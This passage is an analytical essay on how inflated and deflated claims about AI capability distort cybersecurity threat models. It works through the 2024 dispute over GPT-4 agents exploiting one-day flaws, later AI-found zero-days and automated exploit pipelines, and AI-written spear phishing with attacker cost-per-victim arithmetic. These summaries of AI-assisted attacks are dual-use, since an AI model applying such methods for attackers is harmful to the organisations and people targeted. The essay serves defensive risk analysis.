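# How Overstating and Understating AI Capability Distort Threat Modeling

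## How a claim about AI capability enters a threat model

A threat model is a structured account of who might attack something, how they would do it, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm they would do. Companies, hospitals and governments make threat models to decide what to defend first, because they can't afford to defend everything. The US standards agency NIST, in its glossary entry *threat modeling*, describes the practice as a form of risk assessment that covers both attack and defense. The Threat Modeling Manifesto, written by fifteen security and privacy specialists, reduces it to four questions in the section *What is threat modeling?*: what a team is working on, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the team did the job well enough.

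Artificial intelligence enters a threat model at the question "what can go wrong?" Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluent prose and working code, and criminals can use both. How much the models help criminals is disputed. A defender usually has to judge this second-hand, from a company announcement, a test result or a headline.

AI companies also use threat models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's policy, under which the company keeps a threat model for each category of severe risk it tracks and uses it to set capability thresholds. A capability is "High" if it significantly widens an existing route to severe harm and "Critical" if it opens an unprecedented one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies and governments base release decisions partly on tests for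 such capabilities. So a claim like "this model can find software flaws without help" changes somebody's risk estimate, and that estimate affects a budget or a release date.

### From capability to harm

An AI model's capability leads to a victim's loss when attackers adopt the model, their attacks succeed, and those attacks cause harm. Capability here means what a model can do under stated test conditions. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, describe capabilities as "risk sources, not risks in themselves", because harm also depends on what attackers choose to do and how well their targets withstand attack. They warn that testing a capability in isolation can lead to underestimates of risk as well as overestimates.

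Claims about AI capability in computer security use some specialized terms. A vulnerability is a flaw in software, and an exploit is the code or steps that take advantage of it. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. A one-day is a publicly known flaw that the owner of a given system has not yet patched. Testers often measure hacking skill with capture-the-flag tasks, in which the solver must break into a test system to find a hidden string. They can also use a cyber range, a simulated network on which they can run a whole attack, from first entry to final damage.

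A claim can be right at one link of this chain and wrong at the next. Even if a model can find zero-days, a gang that buys stolen passwords for a few dollars may have no reason to use it. The FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025), a standard that companies use to estimate security risks in money, treats the decision to attack as depending on the value, effort and risk that the attacker perceives. Ability is not on that list, though it affects the effort. Similarly, a model may be able to turn public bug reports into working exploits for one-days, but those exploits won't work against a company that has already patched the bugs.

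An unimpressive capability can also increase the threat. Someone who says that a model only writes scam emails a person could write may be right about the capability. But if the model writes them in forty languages for almost nothing, more people will send more of them, and the number of attacks will rise without any new technique. This is why threat modelers talk about uplift, meaning how much better an attacker does with AI than with the tools already available. A model that scores badly on a hard test can still give a beginner a lot of uplift, and one that scores very well can give a professional very little.

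*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) tries to quantify each step from AI capability to harm for nine kinds of cyberattack. It measures capability with two benchmarks, Cybench (40 capture-the-flag tasks) and BountyBench (40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay outsiders to report flaws). It then supposes that criminals have unrestricted use of an AI that can solve tasks up to a given difficulty, and estimates how many attackers there would be, how many attempts each would make, how likely they would be to succeed and how much damage they would do. Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one scenario, an attack on a small company with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. A language model playing five different experts gave estimates for all nine scenarios.

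The human experts varied much more in their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than in their estimates of the chance of success. Part of that difference may be an artefact, since probabilities are capped at 100% and quantities like headcounts are not. Human and simulated experts also disagreed widely on the ransomware scenario, where the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, which seems right. But both groups were reasoning from the same benchmark tasks, and a better benchmark score would not have settled much of their disagreement, because it was about what attackers would do with the capability.

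### Expected loss, with invented numbers

The usual way to turn the chain into a single figure is old. In 1979 the US National Bureau of Standards' *Guideline for Automatic Data Processing Risk Analysis* (1979) told federal agencies how to work out an "annual loss exposure" from the damage an event would do and the likelihood of its happening, so that they could choose safeguards worth their cost. The FAIR Institute still builds risk from the same parts under other names. In plain words:

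expected yearly loss = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × loss per success

In an invented example, a company faces 1,000 attempted attacks a year, of which 2% succeed at a cost of $50,000 each. Its expected annual loss is 1,000 × 0.02 × $50,000, or $1 million. If attackers start using AI, and this triples the number of attempts and doubles the chance of success, the expected loss rises to 3,000 × 0.04 × $50,000, or $6 million. Murray and colleagues would call these changes a volume uplift of three and an efficacy uplift of two. They add a third category, target uplift, for attackers who move on to bigger or better-defended victims, which would show up here as a larger loss per successful attack.

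Two people at the company read about the change and misjudge it. One sees no new technique in the attacks and leaves the estimate where it was. The other has seen a demonstration in which an AI broke into half of its test systems, and puts that 50% into the formula.

| Estimate | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 2% | $1 million |
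| With AI, true figures | 3,000 | 4% | $6 million |
| Reader who sees "no new technique" | 1,000 | 2% | $1 million |
| Reader who assumes 50% success | 3,000 | 50% | $75 million |

The low estimate is too small by a factor of 6 and the high one is too large by a factor of 12.5. Either error can leave the company defending the wrong things. Both readers started from true facts, since there was no new technique and the AI did break into half the test systems.

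The 50% mistake is easy to make because most attacks have several steps, and a demonstration often covers only one or two. Murray and colleagues assume that an attacker must succeed at every step, so they multiply the chances of success at each one. Suppose half of the employees who get a fraudulent email open the attachment, the malicious code then runs 40% of the time, the attacker gets from that machine to an important server 50% of the time, and removes the data unnoticed 20% of the time. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2, which is the 2% above.

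If an AI wrote emails so good that every employee opened them, the overall chance of success would double to 4%, and a headline that AI fools everyone would be accurate. If the AI also made the code run every time, the total would reach only 10%. To get to 50%, it would have to make the first three steps certain and raise the last from 20% to 50%. The same arithmetic can also prove a sceptic wrong. If everyone agrees that the last step is what holds attackers back, a modest improvement there, from 20% to 40%, doubles the losses, even if the model looks unimpressive on everything else.

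The formula suits crimes that happen many times a year, where an average is meaningful. For an attack that might happen once in a generation, such as one with a biological weapon, nobody has a good count of attempts, and a yearly average hides how much damage a single attack could do. The FAIR Institute lets analysts instead give the probability that losses will exceed a certain size within a certain time.

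### Claims that are too high and claims that are too low

An inflationary claim overstates AI capability, or AI's part in attacks, relative to the evidence, and a deflationary claim understates either one. Inflation is the better-known fault. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) defines AI hype as performance claims, "capability narratives" or descriptions of systems that have neither empirical support nor rigorous theory behind them. In *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, a chapter on AI in democratic debate, Sharoff (2026) observes that enthusiasts and people who fear catastrophe both overclaim, because both positions depend on the technology being very powerful.

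Both definitions refer to the evidence available when someone made the claim. In 2018, Microsoft researchers announced that their translation system had reached parity with professional human translators. Later work showed that their experiment could not support this claim. Sharoff notes that the claim looks much more reasonable for 2025 systems. But it was inflationary in 2018, and a threat model built on it then would have been wrong for years.

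The idea that understating AI capability is a hazard in its own right comes from *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021), which is about natural language processing rather than security. Bowman argued that researchers, wary of hype, had begun making equally unfounded claims about the limits of their best systems. The models in the paper are now outdated, but the same errors still occur.

The simplest way to understate AI capability is to apply a result from an old model to new ones. In 2017, Jia and Liang showed that small, automatically generated additions to a reading test could fool the best systems at the time without fooling people. The strongest system they studied scored 81 out of 100 on the ordinary test and 39 on one altered version. By 2019, a newer model, XLNet, scored 69 on that version. Yet in 2020, Linzen cited the 2017 result in an award-winning paper to support a statement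 about "current deep learning systems".

Often the research is quoted accurately but is out of date. Bowman drew a random sample of ten language-model analysis papers from a 2021 conference. None had looked at a model released after the summer of 2019, and five had studied only BERT, a Google model from 2018. The median lag between a model's release and the paper about its weaknesses was nearly three years. Ten papers is a small sample, and a similar check on a later conference that year found a lag of two years. But models could improve greatly between generations. On one test of commonsense reasoning, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while its successor DeBERTa, which researchers could have analysed with the same methods, got 96%.

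A different kind of case concerns the word "understanding". Bender and Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of text cannot learn meaning. Bowman accepts the argument for definitions of meaning that involve a link between language and the world outside it. The argument does not predict how well such a system performs on tasks that consist entirely of text, but other researchers kept citing it as though it did. This distinction matters for a threat model because a fraudulent email can persuade an accountant to transfer money even if the system that wrote it does not understand the text.

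Some test writers set out to make models fail. They try questions on a particular model and keep the ones it gets wrong. The resulting test is useful for finding weak spots, but a low score on it doesn't measure ability, because that model will score zero by construction and similar models will score badly too. Bowman points out that one could build a test in the same way on which a careful human would get 0%, because people disagree about some of the answers.

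Bowman gives two reasons why understating AI capability is harmful. The first is that it damages researchers' credibility. Suppose a company uses a biased system to screen job applicants and finds it useful. If a researcher tells the company that the system does not work, the company will reject the claim, and nobody will then listen to the researcher's accurate warning about bias. The second is that some harms, such as mass disinformation, arise only when the technology works well, and people who think it does not work will not prepare for them. Bowman extends this second reason to possible catastrophe from much more advanced AI, while calling the arguments for such a catastrophe inconclusive.

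Bowman concedes that extreme scepticism about impressive new benchmark scores was rational, because earlier ones had so often led to disappointment. Bowman proposes that anyone reporting a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it. Bowman deliberately proposes no matching rule for successes, because developers make sure that each new model repeats the successes of the last one but have no such reason to preserve its failures.

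Much larger studies have since confirmed the point about lag. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) compared the language models evaluated in 18,574 papers with the best one publicly available at the time of testing. The median paper's model trailed the best one by about 1.3 times the gap between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its later, higher-tier Claude Opus 4.5, and the lag was growing. Yet about half of the abstracts stated their conclusions about "AI" in general. The size of the lag is uncertain because most papers do not give their test dates, which had to be estimated. Among the 746 scorable papers that do give them, the median lag was only a third as large. Either the estimated dates inflate the overall figure, or researchers who report carefully also pick newer models.

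Faster journals would not solve this problem. In *When Technology Outruns Science*, Gabashvili (2026) examined journal articles published after the newest model they tested had a successor. In about four-fifths of them, the successor was already on the market when the journal received the manuscript. Results from an older model may still hold, though. As Gringras and Salahshoor write, "Distance from the frontier is not distance from truth." A newer model might fail the same test, but someone has to run the test to find out.

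### What to ask of a claim

Three questions apply to any disputed claim about AI and attackers, whether the subject is hacking, phishing, disinformation or biology: what exactly was claimed, what had been measured at the time, and what defenders did as a result.

The wording of a claim usually shows which link of the chain it concerns. "The model solved the task" is about capability, "criminals are using it" is about adoption, and people move from one to the other without noticing. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) warns that capability tests are used in policy debates as evidence of danger even when their designers never meant them as risk assessments. It recommends either stating plainly that a result is only about technical capability or also assessing who would adopt the method and what damage it would do.

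Capability measurements need dates, because a claim that later tests confirmed may have lacked evidence when people acted on it. Murray and colleagues report that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, solved 12.5% of the Cybench capture-the-flag tasks in May 2024, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, solved 55%. A claim about what AI can do in such exercises could be out of date within months. Laboratory results also need to be distinguished from observed misuse, the documented use of AI by real attackers. Records of misuse are poor. Jackson and colleagues report that the common systems for tracking vulnerabilities do not usually record whether AI played a part, even when other sources confirm that it did.

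Defenders' actions are the hardest of the three to establish. Victims often keep attacks quiet to protect their reputations, and companies have even less reason to publish the threat models behind their spending. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, OpenAI submits its threat models to an internal group for approval and gets no outside validation. Even when a change is visible, its cause is hard to identify. A bank that starts patching faster in the month after an alarming announcement may be reacting to the announcement, to a regulator, or to an audit it had planned a year before. Unless the bank gives its reasons, outsiders can't tell which from the timing.

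## The 2024 dispute over whether AI agents could exploit software flaws

In April 2024, four computer scientists at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign reported that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, could exploit real software flaws without human guidance. Ten days later, security researcher Chris Rohlf published a rebuttal. He was right about most of the experiment's weaknesses, but he also drew broad conclusions about AI and hacking that one experiment's weaknesses could not support. Some of those conclusions were out of date within months.

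### What the experiment measured

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) collected 15 known flaws in open-source software. Fourteen came from CVE, the public database of software flaws, and one from an academic paper. Thieves had used a version of that last flaw to take $50 million from a cryptocurrency exchange. Eight of the 15 had severity ratings of high or critical.

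The researchers then built an agent, a language model connected to tools that let it act as well as write. Their agent could browse and search the web, run commands and edit files. It took only 91 lines of code, and they tested it with ten models. Each model got the public description of a flaw and attacked a sandboxed copy of the software, and the researchers checked by hand whether it had succeeded.

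GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws, while GPT-3.5 and eight open models exploited none. Two widely used open-source scanners also exploited none, but that comparison is weak because the scanners can't exploit flaws on their own and the researchers could not run them on several of the flaws.

| GPT-4's results | Score |
|---|---|
| Exploited the flaw at least once in five tries, with its description | 13 of 15 (87%) |
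| The same, counting only flaws published after GPT-4's training data ended | 9 of 11 (82%) |
| Single runs that succeeded, with the description | 40% |
| Identified the right flaw at least once in five tries, without the description | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| Exploited the flaw without the description | 1 of 15 (7%) |

The 87% that became the headline figure is the share of flaws GPT-4 exploited at least once in five tries, but it is easy to misread as the chance that any one attack works. A single run succeeded only 40% of the time. If every flaw had offered a 40% chance per try, the chance of at least one success in five would have been 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. The actual figure was a little lower because GPT-4 never exploited two of the flaws and averaged above 40% on the rest.

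The right figure for a threat model depends on how much a failed attempt hurts the attacker. Someone working through thousands of neglected websites can try each one five times and lose a few dollars, while someone attacking a bank that watches its logs may get only one attempt. Neither figure accounts for a defender who notices the attack and responds, because the researchers ran everything in a sandbox.

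Fang and colleagues also estimated that a successful exploit cost $8.80 with the agent, since each run cost $3.52 on average and a 40% success rate meant an average of two and a half runs per success. They estimated that a human expert would cost $25, assuming half an hour's work at $50 an hour, and concluded that the agent was already 2.8 times cheaper.

The researchers measured the AI's cost but not the human's. They took the $50 hourly rate and the half-hour estimate from their own earlier paper, and did not time anyone on these 15 flaws. If a specialist needed only ten minutes, the human cost would be $8.33, slightly less than the AI's $8.80. Ten minutes is plausible for a flaw whose exploit is already public. A hard flaw might take a specialist much longer than half an hour, which would make the AI's advantage larger than estimated. The $8.80 also leaves out the time of the person who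 checks which runs worked. The researchers called these figures estimates meant only to show trends.

### Rohlf's criticism of the paper

Fang and colleagues had stressed that GPT-4 could not have memorized the answers for 11 of the flaws, because they became public after its training data ended. Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, pointed out that an agent with web search does not need to memorize anything. Rohlf found published exploits for 11 of the 15 flaws (a separate count from the 11 above), most of them a few lines long. The flaws' entries in the US government's National Vulnerability Database linked to these exploits, and in many cases that link was the first search result, so GPT-4 could have looked up an exploit and run it.

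Rohlf also informally tested GPT-4 on one flaw, giving it only the description and no search. It failed because the description omitted a detail that the published exploits contain. Running Fang and colleagues' agent on all 15 flaws with search switched off would have come much closer to settling the matter, but they report no such run.

The group released no code, prompts or model outputs, which made it hard for other researchers to check the work. OpenAI had asked the group not to publish the prompts, but the group offered to share them on request. Rohlf thought the secrecy was pointless because defenders should assume that criminals already have similar tools. He also objected to the sample of fifteen flaws, a tiny share of the thousands reported each year. The researchers could only use flaws they could reproduce, and those may well be easier to exploit.

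The paper's own results give the web-search objection some support. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 correctly identified five flaws but exploited only one of them. If a description only told the agent where to look, the agent should have exploited most of those five. The description therefore probably supplied something more, and a lead to a published exploit is an obvious candidate. But with the descriptions GPT-4 exploited 13 flaws, and Rohlf found public exploits for 11, so at least two successes came on flaws for which he had found none. I wouldn't put much weight on either comparison with numbers this small.

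Two months earlier, in *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites*, Rohlf had similarly criticized an earlier paper from the same group for not comparing its agent with existing automated tools. When the researchers tested that agent on about 50 real websites, chosen because they looked old and badly maintained, it found one flaw, which was harmless. The April paper did compare its agent with scanners, but the comparison was poor.

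If Rohlf was entirely right about the experiment, GPT-4 only found published exploits and got them to run, and the claim that it could write exploits by itself was overstated. But the owner of an unpatched server would still have a problem, because an attacker could now delegate work that used to need some skill and a lot of patience. Rohlf accepted that GPT-4 was useful in this way, as an "intelligent scanner and crawler", but did not regard this as a new security capability. That distinction matters less for a threat model than for a research paper, because more attempts at the same chance of success still mean more losses.

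Attackers later used AI for this kind of work. The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes a North Korean group that sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check whether published exploits worked. Google believes this gave the group a collection of exploits that would be "impractical to manage without AI assistance".

### Where the rebuttal went too far

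Rohlf's title denies that agents can exploit one-days, but his argument shows only that Fang and colleagues had not proved they can. He goes further in the rest of the post, concluding that there was still little evidence that AI could discover or exploit complex or novel flaws, that GPT-4's automation did not change the balance between attacker and defender, and that the idea of AI models as dangerous for cybersecurity was a "false narrative".

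The first claim was a fair summary of the public evidence in April 2024. The 7% result and the single harmless flaw found in 50 websites both supported it. The second was harder to justify, because nobody had measured how much AI helped defenders compared with attackers. Rohlf wrote that its potential uplift for defenders was "orders of magnitude larger" than for attackers, but he offered no data, even though his post criticized others for publishing without data. The claim may have been right as a guess about 2024, but it gave security teams no way to tell when it would stop being right.

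Trade publications spread both positions. The Stack, a technology news site, quoted an entrepreneur who expected language models to become the tool of choice for sophisticated hackers. It also asked Alex Bazhaniuk, chief technology officer of the security company Eclypsium, about the paper, and he said it "shows no real evidence". The Stack sided with the sceptics and concluded that creative exploit development still needed people. Its article also attributed to the paper a claim that the agent "does not need to know the vulnerability beforehand". That sentence does not appear in the one-day paper, whose main caveat is nearly the opposite. It fits the group's February paper on websites. ITPro took the sceptical view in its headline, *AI’s use as a hacking tool has been overhyped*.

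Although Bazhaniuk was sceptical of the paper, he mentioned in the same reply that his company was watching the AI Cyber Challenge, a government contest for finding software flaws automatically.

### How long the sceptical view held

The Illinois group had released a follow-up by June 2024. According to its abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities*, single agents "still perform poorly" when they don't know the flaw in advance, but teams of agents do better. The abstract calls such flaws zero-days because the agent did not know about them, but finding a flaw that even the software's maker has missed is much harder.

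An AI publicly met that standard about six months after Rohlf's post. In November 2024 Google announced that its agent Big Sleep had found an exploitable memory flaw in SQLite, a database engine used very widely, including in phones and browsers. Google had directed the agent to recent code changes but could not describe the flaw to it, because nobody knew the flaw existed. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw before it reached an official release. By August 2025 Google had reported a first batch of 20 flaws that Big Sleep had found in open-source software.

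That same month DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. By DARPA's count, the seven finalists' systems found 54 of the flaws that the organizers had planted and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The result shows that by mid-2025 automated systems could find many unknown flaws, but it doesn't show what a language model could do alone, because the teams combined language models with older automated testing tools.

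For roughly six months, the claim about discovering novel flaws was a reasonable reading of the evidence. In 2026, Anthropic ran a cleaner test of one-day exploitation. It gave its Claude Mythos Preview model 18 recent security patches for the Firefox browser, and the model independently built working exploits for eight of the patched flaws.

These results all came from researchers and defenders. Rohlf's other claim, about attackers and defenders, depends on observed misuse, and the sceptical view lasted longer on that question. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group still described attackers' gains from AI in the last quarter of 2025 mainly as higher productivity in scouting targets, deceiving people and writing malware. It had already reported in November 2025 that some attackers were using malware that drew on AI while running.

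On 11 May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed attackers had developed with AI. Well-known criminal groups had planned to use it on a large scale. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second login check after a password, in a popular open-source system administration tool. An attacker still needed a valid username and password. Google worked with the software's maker to fix the flaw and wrote that finding the exploit "may have prevented" the attack.

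Google had "high confidence" that the criminals used an AI model both to find the flaw and to write the exploit, though it did not think the model was its own, Gemini. Its evidence was mostly the style of the code, which had long tutorial-like comments, a neat textbook layout and a severity score that the model had apparently made up. This is good evidence that an AI wrote the script, but weaker evidence that an AI found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model to write the code. Google also argued that the flaw was a mistaken assumption in the program's logic, a kind that language models are good at noticing and conventional scanners tend to miss. This makes it more likely that an AI found the flaw, but does not prove it.

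Some of the coverage dropped these qualifications. HotHardware's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors* treated the event as confirmation that AI had drastically reduced the time needed to turn a flaw into an exploit. One exploit, possibly never used, can't confirm a trend. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, told SiliconANGLE (2026) that for every zero-day traceable to AI "there are probably many more out there". He gave no number, but his reasoning is reasonable, because Google recognized this case by its careless style and would have missed criminals who tidied up their code. Criminals therefore began using AI to develop zero-day exploits by May 2026, and possibly earlier.

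### Newer cases, up to December 2026

In its September 2026 report, Google said it still had not seen a fully autonomous attack pipeline used against real targets. Two months later, its analysts had found one on an exposed server, according to Riley (2026) in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*. The system watched for security patches to popular web software, worked out what each patch fixed, and wrote and launched an exploit. The server also held data stolen from victims. The comments in the code were in Russian, and most of the apparent targets were French websites in media, entertainment and education.

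This is close to the scenario that Fang and colleagues described 31 months earlier. The important difference is that this system started from the patch, so it did not need an exploit that someone else had published. Rohlf's main objection to the 2024 result was that it relied on published exploits. Google's analysts think attackers may prefer patched flaws to zero-days because the patch narrows what a model has to examine.

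Events in the same quarter suggest how quickly exploits can be built. In late August attackers used two flaws in PaperCut, a print management program, before its maker knew of them. Within a day of the flaws becoming public, researchers using language models had working exploits. Four days after disclosure, Riley writes, another campaign hit hundreds of organizations, and the security company GreyNoise believes that its operators also used language models to build their exploits. For comparison, Anthropic cites a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant in which 16 of 25 patched flaws took attackers a month or more to exploit.

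Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that after the makers of the programming language PHP patched two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most of them did not work and were probably AI-generated, so counting exploits on the internet would now overstate the threat considerably. The autonomous systems also left noisy traces that made them easier to detect.

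Google's count of zero-days that attackers used is more informative. It rose from an average of eight a month in 2025 to 11 a month earlier in 2026, then to 22 in August. Otto gives no breakdown by whether AI was involved, and one high month is weak evidence. Still, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded in September that AI was "measurably changing" the pace of both discovery and exploitation. I don't think anyone could reasonably claim by then that AI had changed nothing for attackers. It is still unclear whether AI has helped attackers more than defenders.

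### Did dismissal leave defenders unprepared?

Bowman worried about understatement because people who think a technology doesn't work won't prepare for it. For one-days, preparation mostly means patching quickly. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Verizon's 2026 breach report, as quoted by CyberScoop, found that more than 13,000 organizations fully patched only 26% of the critical flaws in the catalogue in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43.

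The longer patching record doesn't fit the charge that experts slowed patching by dismissing AI exploitation in 2024. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) draws on more than a billion patching records that the security company Qualys supplied to Verizon. Patching got faster from 2022 to 2023 and was fastest in 2024, the year of the dispute. In 2025 it slowed to about its 2023 level, with 35% of cases still open after 28 days, compared with 27% in 2024. But patching was already slow in 2022, before GPT-4 was released and the dispute began.

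Abbasi attributes the relapse to volume. Organizations closed more cases in 2025 than in any earlier year, but the number of cases had grown from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) also notes that the number of catalogued flaws that organizations had to patch rose by nearly half in 2025. Both companies sell products for managing this workload, so they have an interest in describing it as unmanageable by hand. Dataminr's *What the 2026 Verizon DBIR Is Really Telling CISOs*, also from a vendor, disagrees and blames poor prioritization, but neither explanation requires anyone to have underestimated AI.

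The charge is weaker still because every one of these flaws was in the catalogue because attackers had already exploited it. A security manager who thought AI hacking was pure hype therefore had the same reason to patch them as one who feared it. The timing doesn't fit the charge either. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), the report covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, a period that ended more than six months before Google reported the criminals' zero-day.

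Koshy (2024), a sceptic, also recognised the patching problem. Three days after Rohlf's post, Koshy wrote to the security mailing list Dailydave that what matters is the speed of exploits compared with the speed of patching, and that the humans doing the patching were losing. Koshy called this "probably an independent issue" from AI.

If a company takes 43 days to patch a flaw and attackers take 30 days to build an exploit, the company is exposed for 13 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the exposure grows to 42 days, more than three times as long, even though the company patches just as fast. A threat model that kept the old exploit times because an expert had called AI hacking a false narrative would still put the exposure at 13 days. Some companies may have made that mistake, but we can't tell which from Verizon's figures, because a company that dismissed the warning and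 one that believed it but had too much to patch could both take 43 days.

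## AI-written phishing at scale

In phishing, an attacker poses as someone the victim trusts, such as a bank, a supplier or a boss, to get the victim to click a link, type in a password or send money. Spear phishing targets one person, using details of that person's work or life. People argued over whether AI could develop software exploits at all, but few doubted that a language model could write a convincing email. The debate about phishing was over whether this ability mattered, since criminals had been writing convincing emails for decades.

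### The case that better writing changes little

Verizon's 2024 breach report makes the sceptical case. Its analysts looked for signs of generative AI in the incidents and found nothing significant. They doubted that it would help attackers much, because phishing already worked without being sophisticated. If a three-line email about an unpaid invoice gets a criminal into a company, a better-written one adds nothing. Writing is also a small part of the work. The criminal has to get past the spam filter, run a fake login page, defeat two-factor authentication and turn the access into money, and better prose helps with little of that.

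In a test from October 2023, X-Force, IBM's security team, sent employees of a healthcare company a phishing email written either by its own specialists or by ChatGPT. The specialists' email got 14% of its recipients to click and ChatGPT's got 11%, which seemed to support the sceptics. But the specialists usually needed about 16 hours to prepare such an email, while ChatGPT needed five prompts and five minutes, or about half a percent of the time.

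The sceptical argument covers the chance that an attempt succeeds but leaves out how much work each attempt takes, and therefore how many attempts there will be. Spear phishing used to be rare because somebody had to research each target and write to them individually. Language also limited attackers, since a gang with no Danish speaker had to hire one or send messages in poor Danish. A model removes most of this work and most of the language barrier.

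### The 2024 trial of automated spear phishing

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI could carry out an entire spear phishing campaign, including researching the targets. The researchers recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists at universities, offered them $5, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. They then randomly assigned the volunteers to four groups.

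One group got spam that the researchers had toned down until email programs stopped blocking it. Another got an invitation, written by human experts, to join a research project. For the remaining two groups, an AI tool searched the web for information on each volunteer, compiled a profile and had the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet write an email tailored to that profile. In one of those groups, a person could correct the AI's work before the email went out.

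| Email | Tailoring | Clicked the link |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted spam | One email for the group | 12% |
| Human experts | One email for the group, suited to students and researchers | 54% |
| AI alone | A separate email for each person | 54% |
| AI with human corrections | A separate email for each person | 56% |

The human experts did as well as the AI, so the trial shows that a relevant email works better than spam, but not that AI writes more persuasively than a skilled person. It supports the sceptics on that narrow point. Heiding and colleagues note that in several 2023 studies AI had needed human help to match experts, so the trial also shows how quickly the sceptics' evidence became outdated.

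The AI's advantage was that it saved labour. The researchers did the same work by hand for four targets and spent about 34 minutes on each, including 23 minutes of research. The AI did it for about four cents. Its research was accurate and useful for 88% of the volunteers.

The click rates are imprecise because the samples were small. The unrounded figures match 3 clicks from 26 people for the spam and 14 from 26 for the AI emails, so the widely cited gap is a difference of 11 people. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large, but its size is very uncertain. A standard 95% interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from about 1.5 to 14.

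The setting also favoured the attacker. The volunteers had told the researchers their field and where they studied or worked, which made them easy to find online, and they were expecting emails from the study. However, only 60 of the 101 clicked or claimed their reward within a week. Some of the others may never have read their email, which would make the rate higher among those who did. The researchers counted a click as success and did not test whether anyone would have entered a password.

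Later tests have not reproduced the 54%. In 2025 Reuters, working with Heiding, sent phishing emails written by several chatbots to 108 older volunteers, and about 11% clicked. The test included no human-written emails for comparison. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, a 2026 paper on AI email assistants, puts the usual success rate of simulated phishing at roughly 9% to 20%. The IBM and Reuters results fall within that range, as does the result for spam in the 2024 trial.

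Two experiments measured opinions instead of clicks. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) had one group rate the suspiciousness of three AI-written emails and another group rate three real ones, because emailing live targets raised ethical problems. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) varied how much workplace detail the AI put into an email and asked people whether they would open the link. Survey answers are a poor guide to how people handle email on a busy morning, so neither experiment can confirm or correct the 54%.

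### What a victim costs

Heiding and colleagues published enough figures to work out what an attacker spends per paying victim:

cost per victim = cost per email ÷ (chance of a click × chance that a click pays)

The cost estimate assumes that an expert spends 30 minutes on a tailored email, and that someone running the AI spends one minute plus five cents in fees. It values an hour of work at $5.47, an average Russian wage, and assumes that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment, which averages $136. The cost per victim is the cost of an email divided by the click rate times the payment rate. For the expert, with a click rate of 54.2%, this is $2.75 ÷ (0.542 × 0.0235), or about $216, which is more than the average victim pays. For the AI, with a click rate of 53.8%, it is $0.141 ÷ (0.538 × 0.0235), or about $11.

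This comparison is unfair to the expert, who in the actual trial wrote one email for a group of about 25 people. If the half hour is spread over those 25, the expert's cost falls below the AI's:

| Method | Cost per email | Cost per victim |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, a new email for each target | $2.75 | $216 |
| AI, a new email for each target | $0.141 | $11 |
| Expert, one email for 25 similar targets | $0.119 | $9 |

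An attacker whose targets are much alike, such as the students of one university, therefore saves nothing by using AI. The savings come when the targets differ, because one email can't suit a dentist, a town clerk and a shipping agent. Heiding and colleagues similarly say that their expert's email would not have worked on a larger, more varied group.

The least reliable input is the 2.35%, the typical rate at which visitors to legitimate commercial websites become customers. The researchers borrowed it because they found no credible figure for fraud. With their low and high alternatives, 0.6% and 7.9%, the AI's cost per victim is about $44 or $3. The ratio between the table's first two rows stays the same, because the same percentage applies to both. The calculations also leave out the cost of building the tool, which the researchers estimated at $16,120. Under the middle assumptions, an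 attacker would need to email about 10,000 people to recover that cost, so the method suits criminals who work in bulk or rent a tool from someone else.

### How a small trial became a fact about real attacks

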